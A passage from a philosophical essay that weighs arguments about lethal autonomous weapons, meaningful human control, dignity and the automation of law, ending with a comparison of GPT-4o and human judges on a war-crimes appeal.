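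Other plans work only if the enemy believes that nobody will relent. For example, a navy might announce that its weapons will sink any warship that crosses a certain line. The threat fails if the enemy expects the officers to lose their nerve, but a weapon that nobody can recall makes it credible. If a ship crosses the line anyway, the threat has already failed, and sinking the ship may achieve nothing. MacIntosh acknowledges this well-known difficulty and answers that adopting a strategy can change what a person wants, so that carrying out the threat no longer goes against her aims. That may explain how she could follow through without inner conflict, but it does not show that killing the crew would be right, since people can also come to want pointless killings.

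Nobody can recall a bullet once it is fired, so a rule requiring reconsideration at the moment of impact would forbid guns. O'Connell's rule would not forbid them, because a soldier who pulls a trigger decides very near the time of impact. MacIntosh says that a weapon that strikes within seconds differs only in degree from one that strikes after days or years. He is right, but the degree matters, because much more can change in a year than in a second. His second point about recall, that an enemy might take over a weapon its owners can contact by radio, is better.

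Finally, MacIntosh wants to spare people moral injury. If some killing is clearly required to save many others, but would leave whoever does it traumatised, or so hardened that she is more likely to do evil later, he would give the task to a machine. He also imagines several drone operators attacking one target like a firing squad, so that none knows whose drone will kill. If they could track and recall their drones, each might recall his on discovering that it was the fatal one, until the last operator either abandoned the mission or bore the guilt alone.

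In these cases, the killing is assumed to be right. In practice, an operator's distress may be a sign that the killing is wrong. Martha Nussbaum, whom MacIntosh discusses, holds that acting can teach us about morality. Someone who finds that she cannot go through with a killing may have learned that justice calls for mercy. MacIntosh replies that people often know the horror of killing already, and that they can study film of the attack and interview the victims' relatives afterwards. He adds that if the mere possibility of learning something were a reason to reconsider, nobody could ever act.

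The last reply is correct, but the disagreement is about whether hesitation is usually a temptation to shirk a duty, which a good plan should withstand, or a way of noticing something important that the planner did not know. Orwell saw one man holding up his trousers. He did not learn that the attack would kill more people than he had thought. An inquiry afterwards would have been too late to save the man.

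### What a human check is worth

MacIntosh's standard can be applied to the human check itself. In a hypothetical case, autonomous weapons carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are proper and 50 are wrong. The army then adds an operator who must approve each attack. She stops 30 of the wrongful attacks but also 38 of the proper ones, perhaps because she mistakes soldiers for civilians or takes too long to decide.

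| | Proper attacks carried out | Wrongful attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 950 | 50 |
| Human check | 912 | 20 |

The operator stops 68 attacks, of which 30 are wrongful and 38 should have gone ahead, so most of her interventions are mistakes. Let P be the moral value of carrying out a proper attack, and W the moral value of avoiding a wrongful one. The check gains 30W and loses 38P, so it is worth having only if W is more than about 1.27 times P. That is true if, for example, a wrongful attack kills a family and a proper one destroys an empty truck. It may not be true if each proper attack destroys a gun that is shelling a town.

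The risk that an enemy hijacks the link changes the result. Suppose a hijacker could cause 200 more wrongful attacks. If the chance of a hijacking is 5 per cent, the link adds 10 expected wrongful attacks, and the check prevents only 20 overall instead of 30. W must then be at least 1.9 times P for the check to be worthwhile. At a 10 per cent chance, W must be at least 3.8 times P. At 15 per cent, the link is expected to cause as many wrongful attacks as the operator prevents, so the check cannot be worthwhile however bad a wrongful attack is.

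Engineers could reduce this danger by building a link that can cancel an attack but cannot choose a new target. An enemy who took over the link could protect his own forces but could not turn the weapons on civilians. Whether the calculation favors a human check therefore depends on how good the operator is, how secure the link is, and what the attacks are for.

### Meaningful human control

What O'Connell wants is usually called "meaningful human control" in United Nations discussions. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the phrase constructively ambiguous. States can discuss it without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins, but they still have to work out what makes control meaningful. A person who presses "approve" every two seconds is formally in the loop but might catch only 3 of the 50 wrongful attacks instead of 30. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude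 and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, watch it as it works, step in when something goes wrong, and answer for the result.

One compromise is to let the weapon act alone in easy cases and consult a human in hard ones. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects that the weapon would lose the speed and the independence from radio links that made it attractive. It would also have to recognise which cases are morally hard. Sparrow thinks this takes as much moral understanding as resolving them, so a machine we cannot trust to do one cannot be trusted to do the other. This second objection is a little too strong. A weapon could follow a crude rule, such as consulting a human whenever a person is within a hundred metres of the target, without any moral understanding, though such a rule will miss cases that nobody foresaw.

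Another approach varies human control according to the target. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, a preprint, gives duty-based objections priority over objections about consequences. It would allow full autonomy in some defensive systems that attack only objects, such as incoming missiles, and restrict it in weapons that kill people.

Supporters of human control also differ about where the requirement comes from. Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that the rules of distinction, proportionality and necessity implicitly require human judgement. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, instead presents human control as a new principle that nobody needed until machines seemed capable of making lethal decisions. If the requirement is new, its supporters cannot rely on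 existing law alone and must show why a human decision matters morally. They must also show this if the requirement is implicit in rules meant to protect civilians, because a machine that protected civilians better might serve that purpose without a human. Many critics of autonomous weapons therefore appeal to the dignity of the people killed.

### Dignity

An objection based on dignity would still count even if the machine outperformed the operator on every measure in the example. Heyns (2017), a law professor who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, observes that people have always struggled to make sense of death caused by other humans or by nature, and he contrasts both with death by machine. The ethicist Wendell Wallach calls killing by robot *malum in se*, or wrong in itself. Asaro appeals to the human rights to life and due process. According to MacIntosh, Asaro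 also suspects that even people who are liable to be killed have a claim to die by a human decision. Defense One (2015) describes the view that a decision to kill requires "reflection and meaning that machines cannot give", and presents respect for human life as a harder requirement to meet than accountability.

MacIntosh doubts that death by robot is wrong in itself, and adds that even if it is, it may be the lesser evil. He gives four cases:

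- Islamic State fighters are about to overrun your village, and your only defence is an automatic sentry gun.
- You are about to be captured, and must choose between a quick death by robot and a slow beheading by a man.
- A murdered person's dignity requires the killer's death, and only a robot can reach him.
- Someone must execute a person who has done monstrous things, and using a robot spares a decent human from doing it.

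The village example is a strong argument against an absolute prohibition, because hardly anyone would leave the gun switched off to protect the attackers' dignity. But their dignity may still be a reason against using the gun, even if saving the village outweighs it.

The choice between the robot and the beheading changes both the killer and the amount of suffering, so a fairer test would offer two equally quick deaths. In that case, MacIntosh argues, a human killer may add to your anguish by refusing to take pity on you when they could, while a machine is more like an earthquake or a flood and therefore easier to bear. This reverses Heyns's contrast with nature. But MacIntosh also admits that a dying person might prefer a loving spouse to a euthanasia machine. Whether people prefer a human seems to depend on how that human feels about them, and enemy soldiers rarely feel love for the people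 they kill.

The two remaining cases depend on more doubtful assumptions. One assumes that revenge can restore a victim's dignity, and the other that people who do monstrous things lose their claim to a dignified death. Critics who think everyone has dignity will reject the second assumption. Even if it is true, it would not help to justify killing an ordinary conscript, because most enemy soldiers have not done monstrous things.

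MacIntosh also asks why anyone who would accept water from a robot should object to being harmed by one. Someone dying of thirst in a desert would not refuse a bottle of water because a drone had selected him to receive it. The comparison is weak, because we owe people a justification for killing them but usually not for giving them water. An objection to how an army decides to kill therefore need not apply to gifts.

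### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow makes the dignity objection more precise by drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, so that what we do to him expresses an attitude towards him and not just towards the situation. A soldier who shoots at an enemy gunner but stops if the gunner surrenders can meet this standard. When a robot chooses the target, nobody seems to take any attitude towards the person who dies.

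Sparrow then raises a difficulty for his own argument, which rests on the assumption that the robot is the killer. A robot that is not a moral agent may be only a tool an officer uses to kill, so the relationship that matters would be between the officer and her victims. She does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile or lays a mine. If those weapons are compatible with respect for the enemy, an autonomous weapon may be too.

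Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, takes this reply further. An officer decides to attack enemy combatants, and the machine only picks which one to kill. A mortar shell also kills one soldier instead of another because of where he was standing. The mortar crew may understand the value of life because they risk their own, but NATO pilots in the Kosovo war faced little such risk when they dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on people they never saw. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none does.

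Someone could hold that killing becomes less respectful by degrees as the killer knows less about the victim and has less chance to spare him. Killing with a mortar would then be worse than killing with a rifle, and using an autonomous weapon that hunts for days might be worse than either. This view is coherent, but it makes autonomous weapons one of many disrespectful ways to kill, and possibly no worse than a minefield.

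Sparrow instead appeals to convention. Armies recognize that mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong, even though the dead man feels nothing. It is wrong because it expresses contempt, and whether an act expresses contempt depends partly on how people commonly understand it. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin. If so, the officer does have a relationship with the people she kills, but a disrespectful one.

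Defenders of the weapons may answer that the same missile causes the same wounds whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow replies that an officer who sends out a robot does not fire the missile herself. Her means of killing is the whole robot, and using it can be disrespectful even if using the missile is not. This is a reasonable answer, since the objection was about disrespect rather than wounds.

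Sparrow also denies that saving civilians would be enough to justify the weapons. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. We can demand that soldiers never do this, because they are always able to refrain. Sparrow infers that sending a machine we expect to break the rules is defensible only if all that matters is the number of dead. But a well-tested machine's errors, like a careful soldier's, may be neither deliberate nor negligent, so his comparison applies only to badly tested machines.

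Sparrow also does not think that consent would justify using the robots. Villagers might say they prefer robots to frightened young soldiers, but he calls this choice coerced because the same army is threatening them with both. Their preference is still evidence about which threat is smaller, but it does not give the army permission to carry out either.

Sparrow concedes that an objection based on convention is much weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it is enough to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

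### Revulsion and the power to refuse

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can kill without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus warns that disgust is a poor guide, because people are disgusted by harmless things and untroubled by some terrible ones. He thinks human agency, by which he means the ability to refuse an order, better explains the unease. Soldiers have often declined to fire on an enemy they had orders to kill, but an autonomous weapon that has picked out a target will always attack it.

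Combatants have no right to be spared in this way. Leveringhaus answers that rights are not all that matters, and that it can be good to show mercy to someone we may permissibly kill. Many combatants die without having done anything, only because they were within range. Leveringhaus can therefore explain what would have been lost if a perfectly reliable weapon had killed Orwell's soldier, and he need not claim that the man had a right to live or that the weapon would have violated his dignity.

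Leveringhaus admits that the argument may come too late, since bombing from a great height already makes it hard to change one's mind. He still sees a difference, because a bomber pilot has to decide whether to release the bomb, whereas nobody has to decide anything after an autonomous weapon is released. An officer does decide to release the autonomous weapon, but nobody makes a decision near the moment of death, so this argument and O'Connell's support each other. Mines also kill without such a decision. MacIntosh says that the real fault of mines is that armies lay them without a plan for switching them off when the war ends, and that mines which decayed harmlessly would be acceptable. For anyone who values mercy, this solves only part of the problem, because nobody could choose to spare a person who triggered such a mine while it was still active.

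An army can also weigh the value of mercy against saving lives. Leveringhaus accepts that autonomous weapons might be permissible if they greatly reduced casualties, and asks their defenders to prove that they would. Critics who object on grounds of dignity usually refuse to weigh dignity against lives. Their position is more demanding, but it makes the sentry gun in MacIntosh's village harder for them to explain.

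### What the public thinks

Two of these arguments draw on public opinion. Sparrow relies on a shared understanding that killing by robot is disrespectful, and cites a survey that found strong hostility to it. According to MacIntosh, Asaro argues that the law of war includes respect for public morality even before it is written into a treaty, and that the public expects meaningful human control.

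For a newer study by Jungherr and colleagues, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

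| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | Autonomous lethal defence system | "Machines should never…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
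| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5). People agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death, yet gave lukewarm support to a system that makes such decisions. Some may have pictured the system destroying vehicles, or thought that defending one's country justifies an exception. Support for a weapon used to attack would probably have been lower.

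Those who objected to lethal autonomy on principle rated the autonomous system lower, but their objection made almost no difference to their view of military AI as a whole. Believing that AI benefits society predicted people's ratings of the lethal system about four times as strongly as this objection did. The averages may overstate acceptance, because people who gave no ratings tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy. In France 28.5 per cent said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The sample left out Ukraine and other countries at war, whose people have the most experience of drones.

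These results give Asaro and Sparrow some support, because the public singles out killing without human control. They do not show the general revulsion that Sparrow described. No survey could settle whether the weapons are wrong. Respondents judged a one-sentence description that left out how often the system would make mistakes and what the army would use instead. Leveringhaus's warning about disgust applies equally to a lack of disgust, since people have felt comfortable with many practices that were wrong.

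Opinion matters more to Sparrow's argument than to most, because he holds that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on shared understandings. But not every shared understanding creates a duty. If the members of a high caste felt degraded by the idea of being killed by a lower-caste soldier, their enemies would have no duty to send only high-caste soldiers. Sparrow could reply that this convention denies the lower caste's humanity. That is a good answer, but it relies on a standard of respect that does not come from convention.

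It is also unclear whose understanding counts. If the point is to avoid expressing contempt for the enemy, the views of the enemy's society seem to matter at least as much as those of the public at home. MacIntosh allows that an army may have a duty to respect an enemy's ideas about dignity even if they are mistaken, and to accept some danger to its own soldiers to do so. Two armies in the same war might then have different duties.

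Conventions also change. Sparrow acknowledges that it is unsettling to call a weapon evil in itself because of a convention, but he points out that people once widely accepted chemical weapons. If the campaign against autonomous weapons succeeds, he says, we will think its supporters recognised something that was true all along. If it fails and people grow used to the weapons, they may be just as sure that there was never anything disrespectful about them.

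## The argument that the rule of law requires automated enforcement

MacIntosh thinks the absence of a human decision, which critics who appeal to dignity treat as a loss, is often a gain, because people are bad at applying rules impartially. He extends this argument well beyond weapons, concluding that anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to make, administer and enforce the law as far as possible.

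### From impartiality to automation

The argument has five steps:

1. The point of the rule of law is that people live by principles, impartially and to everyone's benefit.
2. Human officials apply principles badly. They are partial and weak-willed, they tire, and they cannot work out everything their principles imply.
3. We have to take people as we find them, but we can design machines without these failings.
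4. So machines could apply the law more faithfully than people do.
5. The rule of law therefore requires us to automate the making, administering and enforcing of law as much as possible.

Good evidence supports the second step. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) is mostly critical of automated judging, but it cites a study of American asylum cases that courts had assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. A computer program would give identical applicants the same answer every time.

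Consistent answers can still be wrong. Noise is error that varies from case to case, and bias is error that goes in one direction. A program that rejected every applicant from one country would have no noise but a great deal of bias. Using one program everywhere removes noise but not bias, and the third step of the argument holds only if machines are free of both.

The fifth step also claims too much. Tasioulas relies on eight principles listed by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must act in accordance with them. Impartial application belongs mainly under the last principle. A machine that applied a secret rule to everyone alike would be impartial, but nobody could plan their life around the rule. Governments also have aims besides the rule of law. So the first four steps give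 at most a reason to automate that other reasons might outweigh.

MacIntosh illustrates the argument with a civil war. An outside power wants to arm one side but fears that, because of past religious conflicts, its allies would also use the weapons to take revenge on their enemies and oppress them. The outside power could instead use autonomous weapons it programmed itself. He thinks these might act more justly, spare more lives and break the cycle of revenge.

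The machines may well be better than a vengeful militia, but the outside power could also send its own disciplined troops or stay out, and the example does not compare the machines with either option. It is also an odd example of the rule of law, because the outside power has already taken a side, and the local people would live under rules that foreign programmers wrote and no local court could review. I-CONnect's *AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a post summarising a book, describes a similar danger within a country, where automated administration looks legal and efficient but weakens the protection law should give people.

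### The people who write the program

One objection is that fallible people will design the machines. MacIntosh answers that they can do so in better conditions than officials usually work in. Unlike a police officer who meets a stranger in a dark alley, programmers can take their time, and colleagues can check their work, overseers can examine it for bias, and interest groups can comment on it.

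This answer works well for failings that come from pressure, such as panic, anger and exhaustion. It works less well for prejudices mistaken for common sense, which can persist however long people have to think. Legislators also have time, advisers and public consultation, and they have passed many discriminatory laws.

The answer also depends on how the machine gets its rules. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law*, a 2018 paper, distinguishes code-driven from data-driven regulation. If programmers write a rule that adds points to a suspect's risk score for living in a certain district, a reviewer can find that line and delete it. A program that learns from past arrests contains no such line. Suppose the police searched one district twice as often as another. The records would show more offences there even if people in both districts behaved the same, and the program could learn to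 treat the first district's residents as more dangerous. Even though its designers had time to deliberate, the program would still depend on data produced by officers working under time pressure.

Reviewers may also fail to notice what a program has learned. Tasioulas mentions one that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. It may have been right most of the time without using any feature of the animals.

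### Two conceptions of law

MacIntosh worries that his argument may assume a false picture of law. On what he calls the rote conception, law consists of applying unambiguous rules literally, without bias or exceptions. On the deliberation conception, law is a continuing argument about what ambiguous rules mean and when they apply. On this second view, lawyers talk as if they were following rules but are largely improvising, and could instead have asked what a virtuous person would do.

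If the rote conception is right, machines could in principle do nearly all the work of applying law. If the deliberation conception is right, they could still do the parts that come close to unambiguous rules. MacIntosh's examples are parking enforcement and income tax, where a computer already processes most returns without human review.

Even parking law needs some interpretation. A machine can easily detect that a car has stayed ten minutes past a two-hour limit. But if the driver was late because she was giving first aid to a stranger, someone has to decide whether the law should punish her. We can tolerate automated parking enforcement because such cases are rare and the city can refund the fine.

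The choice between the two conceptions also affects what impartiality means. An official applies a clear rule impartially by applying it to everybody. But when lawyers reasonably disagree about a rule, two impartial judges may reach opposite verdicts, and even if neither were tired or prejudiced, we would still not know which one the machine should copy. The argument is therefore strongest for laws that need the least judgement. It is weaker for proportionality, which forbids "excessive" harm to civilians and so requires more judgement.

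MacIntosh wants to automate the making of law too. Critics object that robots can only apply rules that people give them. He replies that there are also rules for finding the right rules. He says a constitution limits what a legislature may enact, and a few moral principles, such as respecting natural rights or maximising happiness, mostly lead to the same conclusions about how to behave. He hopes for a "Theory of Moral Everything" that would settle the remaining disagreements.

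But a constitution permits many laws that are not worth having, and legislators most need guidance where the moral principles conflict. Quarantining healthy travellers during an epidemic might save many lives but infringe the travellers' rights. A machine could calculate the lives saved, but someone would have to tell it how much the travellers' freedom matters.

### Following a rule and complying with it

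In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022) argues that following the laws of war is harder than it looks, because people don't notice how much understanding it takes. He identifies three difficulties.

Rules vary in how specific they are. A child given the rule "If the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and place it into the dishwasher" knows exactly what to do and when, while "Treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Some rules also forbid while others permit, and laws include all these types. People grasp the differences intuitively, but programmers have to find a way to represent them.

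The wording of laws is a second difficulty. A 1977 treaty requires armed forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. What they must do depends almost entirely on what people consider "reasonable", which varies between communities.

The third difficulty is that rules have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers read as a ban on assassination, though nobody could infer this from the sentence alone. Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross. But in counter-insurgency campaigns, commanders have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seem to be helping the wounded, because fighters also use such vehicles to recover weapons. To apply both rules correctly, a machine would need to know why each exists.

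Schieman accepts that engineers may overcome these difficulties, perhaps sooner than expected. Language models have already made the second seem easier to overcome, since they learn how people use words like "reasonable" without needing a definition. He also takes seriously the objection that an army needs only a machine whose conduct complies with the law, whether or not it follows the law in any deeper sense.

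He answers that compliance can be accidental. A man typing in his office complies with the law against murder, but that law does not guide his typing. A machine trained on lawful attacks might learn a rule very close to the real one, such as never attacking civilians unless the target is important enough. Its conduct would look perfect until an unusually important target appeared. This is a strong argument for distrusting tests that contain only ordinary cases, but the objection is contingent, since it would not apply to a machine that also complied in unusual cases.

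Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, denies that law can be reduced to an algorithm. Like Purves and colleagues, he relies on Hubert Dreyfus, here for the claim that human understanding depends on bodies, feelings and interests that nobody could write out as symbols. He also quotes a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's mapmakers produce a perfect map as large as the empire, and later generations abandon it as useless. A legal code that foresaw every case would presumably be as unwieldy.

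Machines that learn from examples weaken this argument, as they do the similar one about moral judgement. Kalpouzos's argument is also partly a recommendation that lawyers develop an understanding of law that includes emotion and imagination, so that law does not end up serving the machines. This is a reasonable aim, but it does not prove that law as it stands cannot be automated. His fear that lawyers will adapt law to suit machines is better founded, because MacIntosh suggests doing something similar.

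### Sentencing by remorse score

MacIntosh imagines a machine that gives offenders lighter sentences for greater remorse, which a human interviewer rates from one to ten. He thinks we might come to find this good enough, even though it sounds too crude, because law and morality leave a lot of latitude. He says our ideas about law should perhaps evolve as we try to reproduce them in machines, much as people become more tolerant when they meet other moral cultures.

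The comparison with other cultures is weak. People from another culture can defend their customs, and we may find their reasons convincing. But a program's inability to handle more detail is no reason to think the detail unimportant. An offender who stole to feed her children could fairly complain if the court ignored her motive only because the software had no field for it.

Automation also does not remove the interviewer's partiality. Suppose the sentence in months is 60 minus four times the remorse score, and two robbers are equally sorry. The interviewer gives eight to the one who speaks well and three to the one who mumbles, so the machine sentences the first to 28 months and the second to 48. The machine applied the same formula to both, so the 20-month difference comes entirely from the interviewer. Automation would still help if judges now disagree about how much remorse should count,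 because everyone would get the same formula.

### A judge that picks at random

His other machine judge handles ambiguous law. Each party proposes its readings of the law, and the machine picks one at random. It then searches past cases for statements that support the resulting verdict, and tries another reading if it finds none. In a footnote, MacIntosh adds that where the law is indeterminate, the machine might first look for the reading with the best social consequences and choose at random only if that does not settle the question. He thinks many legal questions have several plausible answers and no uniquely right one. We might find the verdicts acceptable if we did not know that the machine picked the readings at random.

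Suppose two tenants have identical leases and disputes, and there are two defensible readings, one favouring tenants and one favouring landlords. If the machine picks each reading with probability ½ in each case, the chance that the tenants get different verdicts is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. With three equally likely readings that each lead to a different result, the chance rises to two thirds. Choosing at random therefore brings back the noise that automation was supposed to remove.

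MacIntosh could say that both tenants had the same chance of winning. But so did the asylum seekers, because the courts assigned their judges at random, and few people think this made the results fair. It would be better for the machine to record its first choice and apply it to all later cases like it. Similar cases would then have the same outcome, but a single coin flip would settle the law for thousands of people.

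A second defect is that a party can improve its odds by proposing more readings. If a landlord's lawyers propose four defensible readings and a tenant without a lawyer proposes one, a machine that picks among all five at random would favor the tenant only one time in five. To avoid this, the machine would need to pick a party first, then one of that party's readings.

American courts do not tolerate open coin flips. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, describes Helen Brown, a family judge in Michigan who had to decide whether two children would spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. She found the arguments equally strong and settled the matter with a coin flip. The state's highest court censured her in 2003, though she also faced a second, unrelated charge. Yet most courts assign cases to judges by lottery, which makes some verdicts partly random too,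 because judges differ. Samaha also warns that forbidding judges to flip coins may encourage them to feign certainty. If the random judge admits that it decides at random, it is at least more candid than the courts on both points.

*The Judging Game* (Katz and Sandroni, 2025) offers further support. People tend to settle disputes out of court when the law clearly favours one side, so judges see many evenly balanced cases. Even competent and impartial judges may therefore reach verdicts that look like coin flips. But Sandroni does not recommend actual coin flips, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025). In the model, they could do harm because people with bad cases would go to court hoping to be lucky if judges stopped paying attention.

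The random judge would rule out claims it could not defend at all, but it would give a weak claim the same chance as a strong one. Suppose someone has a 10 per cent chance of winning £100,000 from a careful judge, and suing costs £20,000. The expected award is £10,000, so suing is not worthwhile. Before the random judge, the chance of winning rises to 50 per cent and the expected award to £50,000, so the claimant sues.

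### Reasons, mercy and discretion

Even if the random judge's verdicts were acceptable, the reasons it gave would not be what produced them. Tasioulas calls such after-the-fact justification "fool's gold". In his view, the main purpose of the rule of law is to respect people's ability to reason about how to act. A judge should therefore give the real reasons for a ruling, answer for it personally, and engage with the arguments of the people in court. A machine's designers can answer for the system as a whole, but this is more remote than a judge answering for a particular ruling.

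Tasioulas expects defenders of automated judging to reply that human judges often rationalise too. He leaves open how far this is true, but thinks human judging has value because it at least makes real explanations possible. He accepts that people must weigh what a machine judge lacks against gains such as greater consistency with the law, and wants them to do so case by case. Courts are currently more cautious. Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, surveyed the position internationally in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* and found a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not yet replace judicial decisions.

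His argument is about appeal judges and has less force elsewhere. Few motorists want a dialogue with whoever issues a parking fine, provided they can appeal to a person. In war, soldiers do not explain themselves to the people they shoot, but they can explain themselves to an inquiry afterwards, and using a machine might remove that explanation.

Mercy and discretion matter at every level of the law. Suppose a by-law fines anyone who enters a closed nature reserve, and a walker goes in to put out a campfire. A warden who lets her off departs from the rule for a good reason. Tasioulas points out that such departures respond to something real about the case, so they are not noise. Lawmakers can also write leniency into the rules, such as shorter sentences for repentance, and a machine could apply those rules. But lawmakers cannot write an exception for circumstances they have not thought of.

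A warden who can excuse the walker can also excuse his own friends. The United States Supreme Court faced this problem with the death penalty. As Samaha recounts, in 1972 the justices rejected a system that executed so few murderers, and for so little apparent reason, that some on the court compared it to a lottery. In 1976 the court also struck down laws that imposed death automatically for first-degree murder. It required courts to consider each defendant's circumstances, including any argument for mercy, with more guidance than before. The justices would presumably have disliked both the random judge and a strictly rote one. Their compromise is uneasy because the more freedom a court has to consider individual circumstances, the more arbitrary its decisions can be.

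One way to limit favouritism is to let a machine apply the rule and let officials grant only exceptions that help the person concerned, with published reasons. The warden might still favour his friends, but he could not treat anyone more harshly than the rule does. This works for fines and prison sentences because there is time to ask for mercy. A person cannot ask for mercy after a weapon has killed him, so officials have to exercise any discretion before it fires.

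### The limits MacIntosh accepts

MacIntosh agrees that blind obedience is not enough. He argues that understanding law includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and he doubts that another law always permits them to do so when they should. A machine that always obeyed the law would therefore fail to understand what law is. The danger is greater when machines also prevent other people from disobeying. Tasioulas mentions technology that disables a car when its owner misses a payment. An owner with an injured child in the back seat could not break the rule, even though she plainly should.

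This concession weakens the original argument. The rule of law is supposed to stop officials from choosing which laws to apply, but the ideal machine now has to choose. In a footnote, MacIntosh even suggests that the machine should sometimes be idiosyncratic, because someone who always puts duty first has misunderstood morality. He can rightly reply that disobeying for a good reason is quite different from being tired or prejudiced, but the public would then have to trust the machine's moral judgement as well as its consistency.

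He says that only a full moral agent could be trusted to choose its own behaviour and answer for it, and he sets four conditions:

1. It makes choices because they are arguably the right ones.
2. It can justify its choices and respond to opposing arguments.
3. It can learn about morality from others and from its own experience.
4. It is itself a moral patient, a being whose interests others must consider, which requires a disposition to have ends, or goals, of its own.

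The fourth condition comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that moral agents make laws together as beings with ends. In 2014 MacIntosh also required a moral agent to know firsthand what suffering is like. By 2016 he was less sure this was necessary.

This leads to what he calls a strange result, that an unfeeling robot might be fit to rule us but not to vote with us. If we told it all our goals, it might work out better than we could which rules would help each of us most. But an election adds up what people want for themselves, and a robot that does not care what happens has no wants to count. Even its fitness to rule is doubtful when goals conflict. If half a town wants a quiet valley and the other half wants a quarry, the robot needs to know whose wishes should give way, which it cannot learn from a list of everyone's goals.

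Engineers could instead build robots with feelings. These might satisfy all four conditions, but they would also have rights, needs and votes. A factory could make enough of them to outvote everyone else, and it would be wrong to create them without giving them some way to be happy. MacIntosh admits that such problems "might even cancel out" his reason for wanting robots to run the legal system.

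MacIntosh does not spell out a further problem, which is that a robot with interests of its own could be partial to them. For example, a robot with feelings that ruled on a dispute over electricity between people and robots would be judging its own case. He answers that if robots really obeyed Kant's principles, their goals and ours would be compatible, except when resources are desperately scarce. But people who perfectly obeyed Kant's principles would also be impartial judges, so the guarantee of impartiality comes from assuming perfect morality, not from using machines.

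He could avoid the dilemma by stressing that he wants to automate law only "as much as possible", and that full moral agency is necessary only for full participation in it. The 2014 draft allows robots without ends to keep records of human norms, check laws for consistency, and administer and enforce them. This position is coherent and suits the tax computer well. But killing is also a form of enforcement, and a weapon that selects its own targets has to act where the law is ambiguous, where obeying an order may be wrong, and where mistakes are irreversible.

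## How machines and human judges compare in applying legal rules

MacIntosh's case for automating the law assumes that engineers can build machines without the failings of human officials. Researchers have begun to test this by giving the same case to judges and to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody designed these models to be impartial. They learned from vast amounts of human writing, prejudices included, so a purpose-built legal machine might do better. But these are the machines courts already have. Surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

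### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison reuses an experiment on real judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. The briefs focused on one question of law. Some judges were given a precedent that supported the lower court's ruling, and others were given one that went against it. The briefs also described either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant, which had no bearing on the legal question.

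Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and questions of policy but did not mention what the defendants were like.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o almost the same materials that judges and law students had received in an earlier experiment. Like the students, GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like the judges, without success. They call it a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rule alone, regardless of sympathy or fairness in the particular case.

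MacIntosh would hope for this result, though it comes from a single case in which only about sixteen judges saw each defendant. Posner has suggested an explanation that makes the result less reassuring. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions. If judges leave out the sympathy that influences their decisions, a model trained on those opinions will learn only the reasoning they put in writing. Its neutrality would then come from a convention about what judges may admit to, and might not extend to prejudices that do appear in writing.

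### Which state's law?

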